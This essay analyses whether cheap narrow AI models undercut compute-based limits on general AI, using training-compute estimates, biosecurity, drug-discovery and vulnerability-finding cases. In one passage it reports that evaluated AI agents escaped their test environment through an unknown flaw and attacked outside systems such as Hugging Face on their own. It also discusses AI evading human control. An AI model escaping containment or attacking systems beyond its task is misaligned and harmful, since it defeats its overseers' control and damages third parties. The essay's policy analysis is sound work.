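# Narrow AI models on modest hardware, and what they imply for restricting general AI systems

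## The argument and the quantities it depends on

A narrow AI model does only one kind of task, such as predicting the shape of a protein or playing Go. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, handle a wide range of unrelated tasks. The most capable general-purpose models take thousands of specialised chips to train, and governments have tied several of their rules for overseeing them to the amount of computing involved. Some narrow models need far less computing. A university group can train one, and in some fields so can a person with a good gaming computer.

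One argument against relying on such rules starts from the cheap narrow models and ends with the general ones:

1. Some narrow models are dangerous, in that their abilities could contribute to large-scale harm.
2. People can train these models on modest hardware, meaning anything from one gaming graphics card to about sixteen data-centre chips.
3. Whatever made narrow models cheap to train will make general systems cheap to train as well.
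4. Compute governance, which steers AI development by tracking or limiting the hardware it needs, works only while dangerous training requires hardware that authorities can find and count.
5. So restricting large training runs cannot contain general systems.

If general systems stay expensive forever, dangerous narrow models would still fall outside a limit on large training runs. That is a real gap in the policy, but a much smaller conclusion than step 5, which requires general systems to become cheap, and soon enough to matter. The wording obscures this question of timing. A limit that holds for ten years and then fails has not contained anything permanently, but ten years might be what its supporters wanted.

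### Who has argued for which step

Supporters of compute governance acknowledged early that narrow models could limit the approach. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for governing AI through its hardware, but include a section on specialised models that need little compute. Their example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ training operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. The example shows only that such a model can be trained with little compute. If models like this could do significant harm, they write, compute governance might fail to stop them, or might burden harmless work in the attempt. They consider the approach best suited to risks from "a small number of hugely compute-intensive general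 models".

Sastry and colleagues also expect any fixed level of ability to get cheaper every year. They answer that the most capable models of the day will keep getting more expensive, so regulators can still reach the few developers who build them. This is a good answer if the danger always comes from the most capable models, but a poor one if systems become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, because that level will get cheaper every year.

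Puri (2026), a researcher at the RAND think tank, goes further on the danger of small models. *Small models, big threats* estimates the computing power that disinformation botnets, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns would need. Ten V100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, would cover the upper estimate for every campaign in the study, and they cost thousands of dollars second-hand. This gives the argument only limited support, because most of the models are small general language models, the estimate covers running them but not training them, and fraud is less severe than the catastrophes that people who want to limit large training runs usually have in mind.

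Both sides of the debate agree that restricting general AI depends on hardware that can be counted. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours strict limits on AI development, gives two conditions for a training limit to work. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and anything that developers can train below the limit must remain non-dangerous. Barnett accepts that compute governance would probably be infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett's concern is better training methods, which reduce the computing that a given ability requires. The paper discusses narrow models mainly as something to leave unrestricted, and its plan allows for training runs "aimed at narrow, safe domains".

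Others arrive at something like step 5 without relying on narrow models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guesses that developers will one day train human-level AI from scratch on roughly one gaming card. Tens of thousands of actors could then do it, and knowing where the giant data centres are would help governments only marginally. Byrnes's evidence is the human brain, a single design that learned farming, science and rocketry without modification. To Byrnes, this suggests that a far more efficient learning algorithm exists but has not yet been found. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that its claim about a sudden breakthrough by a small group rests on intuition alone.

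A more recent version of the argument starts from general models already on the market. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum user backslashN took this as very bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that whether it is bad news depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities turn out to need. That seems right, but nobody in the exchange gave a figure.

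Researchers also disagree about what a limit is for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that Hooker misjudges their function. They want a threshold to act as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, with better tests used to decide on safety measures. Such a filter can be useful even if it misses some dangerous models, but a prohibition meant to contain a technology can tolerate far fewer misses. Step 5 is an objection to that kind of prohibition.

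None of these papers uses cheap narrow models as evidence that general ones will become cheap. That inference is specific to the argument here and needs its own support.

### What "narrow" means

Narrowness is a matter of degree. A Go program is near one end of the scale, a large language model is near the other, and a model that reads DNA, RNA and protein sequences is somewhere in between. The European Union's AI Act still has to draw a line, because it puts duties on providers of general-purpose models. In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which models those are, with an indicative figure of 10²³ training operations. As the law firm Freshfields explains, a model that only transcribes speech or sharpens images is not general-purpose however much computing went into it, while a model below the figure can qualify if it competently does a wide enough range of tasks. The ability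 to generate language counts as a strong sign of generality. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't define how much generality is "significant".

People also use "narrow" for three different properties, and they come apart:

- **Narrow training data.** AlphaFold 2 learned from protein sequences and structures. An image sharpener may learn from photographs of everything under the sun, and it still has only one skill.
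- **Narrow ability.** This is what the trained model can do, whatever it learned from. The Commission's guidelines test for this.
- **Narrow use.** A railway company may put a large language model to work on timetable questions and nothing else. The model can still write code and discuss chemistry.

Only some of this affects cost. The railway's chatbot was as expensive to train as any other copy of the same model, so its narrow use is no evidence that dangerous abilities are cheap to train. AlphaFold 2, by contrast, has a narrow ability with a very wide range of uses, from basic biology to drug discovery. The claim that narrow models cost little has to refer to models with a narrow ability, and usually narrow data too. The rest of the discussion uses "narrow" in that sense.

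### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's speed the car's speed. In an example from Heim and Koessler, an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations if it runs at that speed for a week. A developer who runs a thousand of them for that week uses a thousand times as much compute.

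For language models there is a standard shortcut:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four more. So training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²³ operations. This matches the Commission's reasoning, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, that a one-billion-parameter model needs roughly 10²³ operations on a large dataset.

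The 6ND shortcut works for language models but can be inaccurate for other networks. Image and protein networks often apply the same parameter many times to a single example, so they need more operations than 6ND predicts, and those operations have to be counted directly.

There is also no agreed rule about which training compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and largest phase, because later fine-tuning on smaller datasets usually adds about 1%. The AI Act's recitals also include fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. The choice rarely changes the total much for a large language model, but it can for a narrow one. Heim and Koessler note an exception in Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training.

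The amount of compute used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations, can give regulators a rough indication of its danger. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is the error in its predictions. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, and they claim this only for general-purpose models. The proxy quickly becomes unreliable across different types of model. A protein model trained with 10²³ operations can be the best in the world at its task, while a language model trained with the same number is small by any current standard.

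### Why regulators look to the chips

Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power, and only computing power is physical. Once someone publishes a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can easily copy it, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. By contrast, whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time, and an inspector can count chips and look up their speed.

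Large numbers of AI chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a machine with 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's 2022 data-centre chip, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The supply chain is also narrow, with one manufacturer making most of the world's advanced AI chips. Data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, so a rule covering only them would leave nearly all computers unaffected. However, someone could put a data centre underground, and finding a data centre does not reveal what it is computing.

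Most of these advantages shrink as the cluster gets smaller. On the same power figures, sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car and too little for a satellite to pick out. The first safeguard Sastry and colleagues list is to exclude small-scale computing from governance altogether, to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. Narrow models that need only small clusters are therefore deliberately left outside the policy. Covering them would mean monitoring ordinary people's computers, a far more intrusive policy than the one Sastry and colleagues were defending.

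### How far modest hardware gets

One way to measure the gap between modest hardware and the models the rules cover is to count the operations the hardware can perform in a year. A gaming card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 3 × 10²¹ in a year of uninterrupted work. Sixteen H100s that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each perform about 2 × 10²³ in the same time. That speed is about 40% of the H100's maximum of 9.9 × 10¹⁴, which allows for the time chips spend waiting for data and for each other.

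The thresholds in force for general models are much higher. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. Both laws attach duties to these models but do not ban them. The table gives the time each set of hardware would need, with the 20,000-chip machine for comparison.

| Hardware | 10²³ operations | 10²⁵ (EU) | 10²⁶ (California) |
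|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | 32 years | 3,200 years | 32,000 years |
| Sixteen H100s | 6 months | 50 years | 500 years |
| 20,000 H100s | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks | 5 months |

A strong narrow model can be cheap to train. The sixteen H100s could train AlphaFold 2, which took under 10²³ operations, within half a year. Renting them for a full year costs about $250,000 at $1.80 per chip-hour, a price that Heim and Koessler use and consider optimistic. At the same price and the speeds above, 10²⁶ operations cost about $125 million. Their own estimate is $70 million, which implies faster chips. The sixteen chips would need five years to reach even a proposed treaty limit of 10²⁴ operations, which is far stricter than any limit in force.

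The table makes small machines look more capable than they are because it counts only arithmetic. Training also requires holding the model in memory, and Barnett puts the parameters of the largest open models at around a terabyte, while a gaming card holds a few tens of gigabytes. Few developers would start a fifty-year training run rather than wait for better chips.

On the other hand, the legal thresholds may be too high to mark where dangerous ability begins. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some highly capable models, and said the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June. At today's speeds, the person with sixteen H100s would still need fifty years to reach that lower figure. For step 3 to hold, the compute needed to train a general system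 at the EU's threshold would have to fall by a factor of about fifty to fit into one year on that cluster, and by about 3,000 to fit on a single gaming card.

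## When a narrow model is dangerous in its own right

Step 1 of the argument requires a narrow model that adds to the harm people can do. AlphaFold 2 took little compute to train, but it has mainly helped biologists.

### More people, or worse harm

A model can add to that harm by widening access, which gives more people an ability that experts already have, or by raising the ceiling, which lets experts do something nobody could do before. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead applies this distinction to biology. Chatbots might help novices do work that trained scientists can already do. Some biological design tools might help trained scientists make a pathogen that spreads more easily, or kills more people, than any known one.

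Halstead estimates that thousands of people can already build viruses from scratch without AI. A model that helped less skilled people do this would add to that number, while a model that extended what experts can do would let those people make viruses they can't make now.

The ceiling is also much harder to test. An evaluator can check whether a chatbot gives away what experts know. To check whether a design tool raises the ceiling, the evaluator might have to produce a new dangerous design and build it, which Halstead considers too risky and too expensive. Halstead wants governments to start with what scientists have already published about their tools, so most of the evidence is indirect.

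### Misuse and loss of control

In both cases a person wants to do harm and the model helps. Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't correct or stop it. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, list evading human control as a possible future capability, along with exploiting software flaws and helping to build bioweapons. They expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Their exception is specialised biological models, where the concern is misuse rather than loss of control.

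It is hard to see how a protein model could evade its operators, since it only turns a sequence into a structure. A Go program plans many moves ahead, and better than any person, but only about stones on a board. To resist its operators, a system would have to plan about the world they live in, including the hardware it runs on, and about how it could affect both. A system that could do this would already have a large part of what people mean by generality.

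Harm can still become uncontrollable without any of this. A computer worm spreads beyond its author's control without planning, and so would a pathogen designed with a narrow tool. In these cases the product escapes, not the model, so preventing them means preventing misuse and accidents.

The distinction is least clear in software. AI systems run on computers, so a model that is good only at breaking into computers has a skill relevant to its own containment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment, then attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a review of what AI can do in software security, reports that the agents turned to these targets without human direction and kept going for days to weeks. These were general models, and besides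 finding flaws, they had to choose where to go next and keep a long operation running.

### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxicity

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues published a demonstration that people still cite as a warning about narrow models. Urbina and Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that had agreed to give a talk at a Swiss government conference on weapons risks. As Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the company's software proposes new molecules and scores them, normally rewarding predicted medical activity and penalising predicted toxicity. For the talk, the team rewarded toxicity instead. In under six hours on an in-house server, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including known chemical weapons. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery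 Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes the machine as a 2015 Mac, but either would count as modest hardware.

This is good evidence that turning a helpful narrow model towards harm can be cheap and quick, but much weaker evidence of danger, because the toxicity figures were predictions from another model and the team decided not to make or test anything. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes have shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating so many candidates so fast could still help people make weapons faster. These views are compatible, because a list of candidates saves time only at the start of a long process.

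The six hours also exclude most of the work. The company had already built the generator and the toxicity models, and its staff had decades of experience with this kind of software. So the demonstration shows what experts could do, but is little evidence that a novice could do the same. It is unclear how much it increases the harm even experts could cause, since known nerve agents already kill in tiny doses.

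### What biological models can and cannot do

Biology offers a stronger case, because a pathogen can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, draws on expert interviews and describes steady, incremental progress, with protein design the strongest area. RFdiffusion3, which the University of Washington released as open-source software in December 2025, does in one model what used to take several and runs about ten times faster than its predecessor. Specialised models still beat large, general-purpose DNA models at some tasks, such as predicting how active a gene will be.

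Today's biological tools are weak at predicting cases unlike their training data, including the effects of mutations in viruses. A pathogen worse than any known one would differ from the known ones in some important way, so a tool for designing it would have to predict such cases well. Halstead also thinks that most biological tools pose limited risk. But when Halstead was writing, nobody had published a risk assessment of these tools, and researchers may keep much of that work secret for fear of spreading dangerous knowledge, so the public record could understate the risk.

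A design also has to become a physical thing, and laboratory skill is still a serious obstacle. NTI summarises three studies of whether language models help people who are not experts:

- A randomised trial found no statistically significant benefit for novices doing hands-on laboratory tasks, as of mid-2025.
- A second study found higher completion rates with a language model, but it was too small to rule out chance.
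- The third found substantial help with biology tasks done entirely on a computer.

Robots have not removed the obstacle either. In a collaboration with Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory. But NTI's experts say such laboratories can automate particular workflows but cannot switch between tasks as a human researcher does. They think systems that design, test and retrain in a continuous loop could change this within two to five years, and might remove the need for laboratory expertise.

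Getting the materials is a second, weaker obstacle. The price of made-to-order DNA fell by a factor of 1,000 between 2000 and 2016, and Halstead notes that only some of the companies selling it check orders. A US bill from February 2026 would make those checks compulsory. NTI adds that checks which compare orders with known pathogens could miss a new design. Still, a good check would work equally well whether the design came from a cheap model, an expensive one or a person without AI.

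### Finding flaws in software

Work on software needs no laboratory, so an AI system can in principle do the whole job. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company gave it only to selected partners, so they could start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Within days, the security firm AISLE reported that small, cheap models could recognise some of the same flaws. If small models could do the whole job, restricting Mythos would have protected very little.

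The small models' success depended on how much help they had. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight cheap models a function, or short block of code, that contained a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and told them where the function's input came from. All eight found the flaw, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token. But someone had already picked out the right function from the entire operating system, and Fort calls the results an upper bound on what the models could do in a fully autonomous search. Most of the models missed a subtler flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Most also reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after it had been repaired, so the perfect score may partly reflect a tendency to call any code vulnerable. Fort's company, AISLE, has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a system that can run on many different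 models.

Two other groups withheld some of this help. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from another security company, Semgrep, tested five models on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, eight times each. None of the five, three of which were leading commercial models, reliably found either flaw when given the whole file. When given only the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified a key part of how the flaw worked in all eight attempts, and the cheaper Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six.

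David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, also gave models the right file but not the function. They used six flaws linked to Mythos and allowed three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts. The open-weight model Kimi K2 found it in none, although it had recognised the FreeBSD flaw in Fort's test when shown only the function. The study also lists one success for "Claude Opus 4.7", but the identifier it gives belongs to the much older Claude Opus 4, so the result is not evidence about the newer model. Even the best of the three models failed in most of its attempts, so finding the right place within a file is hard for large models too.

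Later tests, which also gave the models help, had better results. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, also from AISLE, told ten small or inexpensive models which files to inspect for 95 real flaws. After four passes, GPT-OSS 20B had found 40 of them and the best model 65. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, gave models a written description of each flaw and asked them to trigger it. A model with 4 billion parameters succeeded in 14 of 30 runs, and the best models, most of them with 27 billion, succeeded in 21. A compressed 27-billion-parameter version succeeded in 19, and its parameters take up only 14 gigabytes, which would fit on a good gaming card. But these models were reproducing known flaws, which is much easier than discovering new ones.

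These small models are all general language models that can write a poem or plan a holiday, though not as well as a frontier model. Their results are evidence that general ability takes less computing power than it used to, but they have little bearing on whether a narrow model can be dangerous.

Two studies come closer to testing a narrow model. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a model with about 4 billion parameters that scores a fixed set of answers to a question instead of writing text. On three desktop machines, each listed at under $7,000, they searched more than 4,000 software projects and confirmed 187 flaws. The model did only a small part of this work, ranking code for review after fixed rules had flagged it as suspicious. Stronger AI agents and people then checked the code. In a separate test on 75 publicly known flaws, the model ranked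 the faulty function among a project's top 25 in 16 cases, compared with about 11 expected from random ordering.

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what a narrow model can do on its own, because the models received very little help. Each model received a whole software project and a general description of one type of weakness, and had to name the files that contained it. Antares-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model trained for this job, scored 0.223 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.229. General models of about the same size as Antares-3B scored below 0.04. Specialised training therefore closed almost the whole gap with the frontier model, although both scores are low. Antares-3B also raised many false alarms. After developers had fixed the flaw, it correctly reported nothing in only 3% of projects, compared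 with 28% for GPT-5.5, so a person or another system has to sort the real flaws from the rest.

Only general models can do the whole job, and some of them are now free to download. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about eight months on security benchmarks. GLM 5.3, released in August 2026, turned browser flaws into working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. But some open-weight models are far too large for a gaming card. GLM 5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, has 753 billion parameters.

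So far, the effect on actual attacks is hard to see. The number of publicly recorded flaws more than doubled in 2026, but Lbath and colleagues found no decrease in the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first known attack. Defenders may be keeping up, or attackers may not be using these systems much yet, but the records aren't enough to tell which.

### Whether the tool needs a skilled user

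One objection to all these cases is that a narrow tool is harmless without a skilled user. The drug-discovery team needed its own experience, De Wachter and colleagues needed people and stronger agents to check their model's suggestions, and Halstead thinks novices are unlikely to get far with biological tools, which require both scientific knowledge and programming skill. On this view, the danger comes from a small number of experts, who could do serious harm without AI anyway.

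The reply is that general assistants now supply some of the missing skill. Halstead expected them to take requests in plain language, choose and program the right biological tool, and explain the results, but they were not good enough at the time. NTI reports that by 2026 coding agents could write, run and debug the code these tools need, and could help create new tools. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic judged that their newest models gave meaningful help to people with some technical background, though not at the level of an expert in designing new catastrophic weapons.

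This reply works better for software than for biology. An assistant can do nearly all the work of finding a software flaw, and newcomers already seem to be benefiting. Lbath and colleagues report that people with no earlier credit for finding a flaw received 70% of the credits in public records in 2026, up from 51% the year before. In biology, an assistant can do the computer work, but someone still has to do the experiments.

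The reply also weakens the argument it is meant to defend. If a novice needs a general assistant to use a narrow tool, then restricting the assistant still reduces the danger. NTI's interviewees complain that the safeguards in commercial assistants often block legitimate biology, so the restrictions have some effect. They will be less effective once open-weight assistants are good enough to give novices this help, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

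### Which dangers can be narrow

A narrow model could most plausibly increase the harm skilled users can do when the hard part of the job is one well-defined prediction and they can do the rest themselves. Biological design fits this description best, if the tools get better at predicting unfamiliar cases. Helping more people cause harm seems to require a general model, because a novice can get stuck on anything from installing the software to working out why an experiment failed. Even the cheap fraud and disinformation campaigns in Puri's study mostly use small general models. In software security, a narrow model can point to the right files, but finding and confirming a flaw in them has so far relied on general models, older testing tools or people.

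Step 1 of the argument holds in a modest form, because some narrow models could help skilled people do more harm than they otherwise could. But much of the case for restricting general systems rests on the fear of losing control of them, and loss of control seems to be the danger that depends most on generality. This is a problem for the argument, because a protein model that runs on modest hardware is no precedent for losing control of a general system.

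## What it takes to train a specialised model from scratch

According to step 2 of the argument, people can train dangerous narrow models on modest hardware. Developers rarely publish the training costs of dangerous models, so most of the evidence comes from harmless ones that play games, solve puzzles or predict how proteins behave. The models discussed here all started from random parameters. A developer can also fine-tune a general model into a specialist, but then someone else has already done most of the training.

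### Why a narrow task can be cheap

Some tasks have an exact rule for scoring every attempt. A Go program can play against itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won, so it doesn't need human games or human judges. How much it practises depends only on how fast a computer can play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presents a fast simulator for an online strategy game in which two players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. The simulator plays 42.8 million turns per second with random moves on one H200, a data-centre chip with more memory than the H100. A person would need about eight months to play that many turns in a browser.

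Exact scoring doesn't help a program learn if it never wins. An untrained Generals.io player almost never finds a distant enemy base by chance, so it has almost no wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues got round this by starting with the two bases a few squares apart and moving them further apart as the player improved.

Narrow tasks also tend to have small, regular inputs. A Go board has 361 points, and each is empty, black or white. A protein can be written as a string of letters from an alphabet of twenty. A small network can learn the patterns in such inputs from relatively few examples, especially if its developers make more examples by rotating a board or swapping one digit for another throughout a Sudoku.

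Where no simulator exists, a model can learn from a clean dataset instead. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades and deposited in a public database in a standard format. That work cost far more than training the model, but it doesn't count as training compute.

Finally, a narrow model does not need broad knowledge. A chatbot has to store facts about chemistry, cooking and case law in its parameters, but a Go program needs none of them. Geiping and Goldstein (2022), in *Cramming*, tested how good a language model could get with one day of training on one consumer graphics card. Their model came close to BERT, a Google model from 2018. Better methods helped, but they did not remove the need for compute, because performance still closely followed the scaling laws observed in much larger runs.

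A narrow task can still require broad training if its skills build on each other. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, showed this with an artificial task in which a network must determine whether a string of ones and zeros has an odd or even number of ones in 16 particular positions. None of the 40 networks trained on this task alone learned it within two billion examples. When the training also included four easier tasks, each covering four of the 16 positions, 27 of the 40 networks learned the hard one. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a large body of text. It is unclear how many real tasks are like this one, but for those that are, a narrow model would need more training than its narrowness suggests.

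### Games and puzzles

The example that took the least computation is a network with 1.3 million parameters that plays DOOM, a shooting game from 1993. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt, 2026) describes how the three researchers trained it on about 31,000 frames from two hours of play by one of them. Software turned each frame into a grid of text characters, each with a distance attached, and the network learned to predict which of four actions the human had chosen. Training took 50 passes through 28,480 frames of about 1,024 tokens each, or about 1.5 billion tokens in total. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, that is about 10¹⁶ operations, which a gaming card could in principle perform in two minutes.

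The network killed 178 enemies in ten episodes. Four language models, one of them with 120 billion parameters, killed 13 between them in 28 episodes. Part of the difference was speed, since the small network chose an action in 31 milliseconds and the language models took between 0.6 and 13 seconds. When Golchinfar and colleagues made each decision cover a longer stretch of the game, the network led by only 10 to 6. None of the four was a leading model, and all had to read the scene as text although they can process images. The small network has played only one arena. The experiment is good evidence that a simple reflex costs almost nothing to train, but weaker evidence that small networks are better than large ones, even at DOOM.

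Go requires long-range planning, and the first programs to master it without learning from human games took a lot of computing power to train. DeepMind's AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips for several days, or about 41 chip-years. Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, took 74 chip-years on V100 GPUs. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, then trained KataGo on about 27 V100s for 19 days. KataGo surpassed ELF after 1.4 chip-years, about a fiftieth of ELF's total on the same type of chip. The comparison with AlphaZero is rougher because it used different chips.

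To find out where the savings in computing came from, Wu removed one technique at a time in two-day training runs. One technique was to search deeply on only a quarter of the moves, so that the program finished more games in the same time. Another was to predict who would own each point on the board at the end, as well as who would win. This gave the program feedback on each part of the board, which made it easier to learn where a game went wrong than from the result alone. Together, the techniques made training about nine times faster, and those specific to Go accounted for a factor of about 2.6. Wu thinks nine is probably an underestimate, and attributes some of the remaining savings to better engineering.

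Training programs to play games with hidden information now takes less compute too. In Stratego, players cannot see the ranks of their opponent's pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a superhuman Stratego program. Its main training run took sixteen H100s for a week, and a second network, which infers the hidden pieces, took four H100s for four days. The main run used about 1/500 of the compute of an earlier system that had not reached the level of the best humans. The Generals.io player has only 15 million parameters and trained for a week on four chips. It came first in the game's public rankings for ten weeks in a row and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

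*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced an even smaller puzzle-solving network, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only two layers and, for most puzzles, 5 to 7 million parameters. It runs these layers repeatedly, each time updating an internal scratchpad and then revising its answer. After training on 1,000 hard Sudokus, each reshuffled 1,000 times, it solved 87% of 423,000 new ones. Three language models from early 2025 solved none. Training took less than 36 hours on one L40S, a data-centre graphics card.

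The same design, trained for about three days on four H100s, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37%, but Grok 4, another language model of the time, scored 67%. The Tiny Recursive Model is much narrower than these scores suggest. The version that did best at Sudoku solved no mazes, and the ARC version learns a separate code for each puzzle, so a new puzzle would probably require more training.

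Doubling the number of layers made the Sudoku results worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that there was too little data, so the larger network memorised its examples instead of learning how to solve the puzzles. If so, the model needs little computing power partly because its training data was too limited to support a larger one.

### Proteins and drug molecules

Protein language models learn by guessing hidden letters in protein sequences. Researchers then use them for tasks such as predicting what a mutation will do. Frey, Joren and colleagues (2023), in *Cramming Protein Language Model Training in 24 GPU Hours*, limited themselves to one day on one graphics chip, including data preparation, and used no existing model. Their network of 67 million parameters predicted the effects of mutations about as well as a model with 3 billion parameters that had trained for more than 15,000 times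 as long.

Fully trained models still did better on structural tasks, such as predicting where two proteins touch. Frey and colleagues also found that the final adjustment to each task sometimes mattered more than the original training, so some of their tests may not reliably distinguish well-trained models from hastily trained ones.

Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues (2026) used more hardware for about the same length of time in *ProtModernBERT*, training a 140-million-parameter model on 96 A100s for 20 hours. It roughly matched ProtBERT, an older model that took ten times as much compute. They report a total of 5.8 × 10²⁰ operations, but their figures for running time and efficiency imply nearer 10²¹. Few small groups own 96 A100s, but sixteen H100s could do the same work in a day or two.

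Protein design is closer to the dangers in step 1. The design tool RFdiffusion3 took seven days to train on sixteen H200s, according to *Emyx* (2026). Emyx, a newer design model, took half as long on half as many chips. *HD-Prot* (2025) reports that an older model, MultiFlow, was trained from scratch in three days on four A6000 workstation cards. A university group could therefore train a tool of this kind without a large cluster or help from the companies that own one.

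Predicting how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein can take even less computation. Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026), in *STORM*, combined 15 small networks with about 20 million parameters in total. Training took less than half an hour on one L4, a small data-centre card, and they project that it would take 80 minutes on a laptop's graphics chip. They estimate that training Boltz-2, a much larger model, would take 270,000 hours on the same L4. STORM was more accurate than Boltz-2 on one test and about as accurate on three others. But neither was very accurate on the largest test, where the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.35 for STORM and 0.30 for Boltz-2. Boltz-2 can also predict the molecules' three-dimensional structure, which STORM can't, and much of its training went into that.

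The table gives the number of operations for each case and an estimate of how long it would take on the hardware used for comparison earlier. The figure for ProtModernBERT was published, and those for DOOM and STORM come from the 6ND formula. The others come from chip-hours, assuming that data-centre chips ran at 40% of their top speed and the single cards at the speed of a gaming card. The Generals.io figure also assumes that its four chips were H200s, like those Straka and colleagues used in smaller tests.

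| Model | Operations | One gaming card | Sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOOM player | 10¹⁶ | 2 minutes | seconds |
| STORM | 10¹⁶ | 2 minutes | seconds |
| One-day protein model | 10¹⁹ | 1 day | under half an hour |
| Tiny Recursive Model, Sudoku | 10¹⁹ | 1.5 days | half an hour |
| Tiny Recursive Model, ARC-AGI | 4 × 10²⁰ | 7 weeks | 18 hours |
| ProtModernBERT | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2 months | 1 day |
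| Generals.io player | 10²¹ | 4 months | 2 days |
| KataGo, 2019 | 2 × 10²¹ | 8 months | 4 days |
| RFdiffusion3 | 4 × 10²¹ | 15 months | 1 week |
| Ataraxos | 4 × 10²¹ | 17 months | 8 days |

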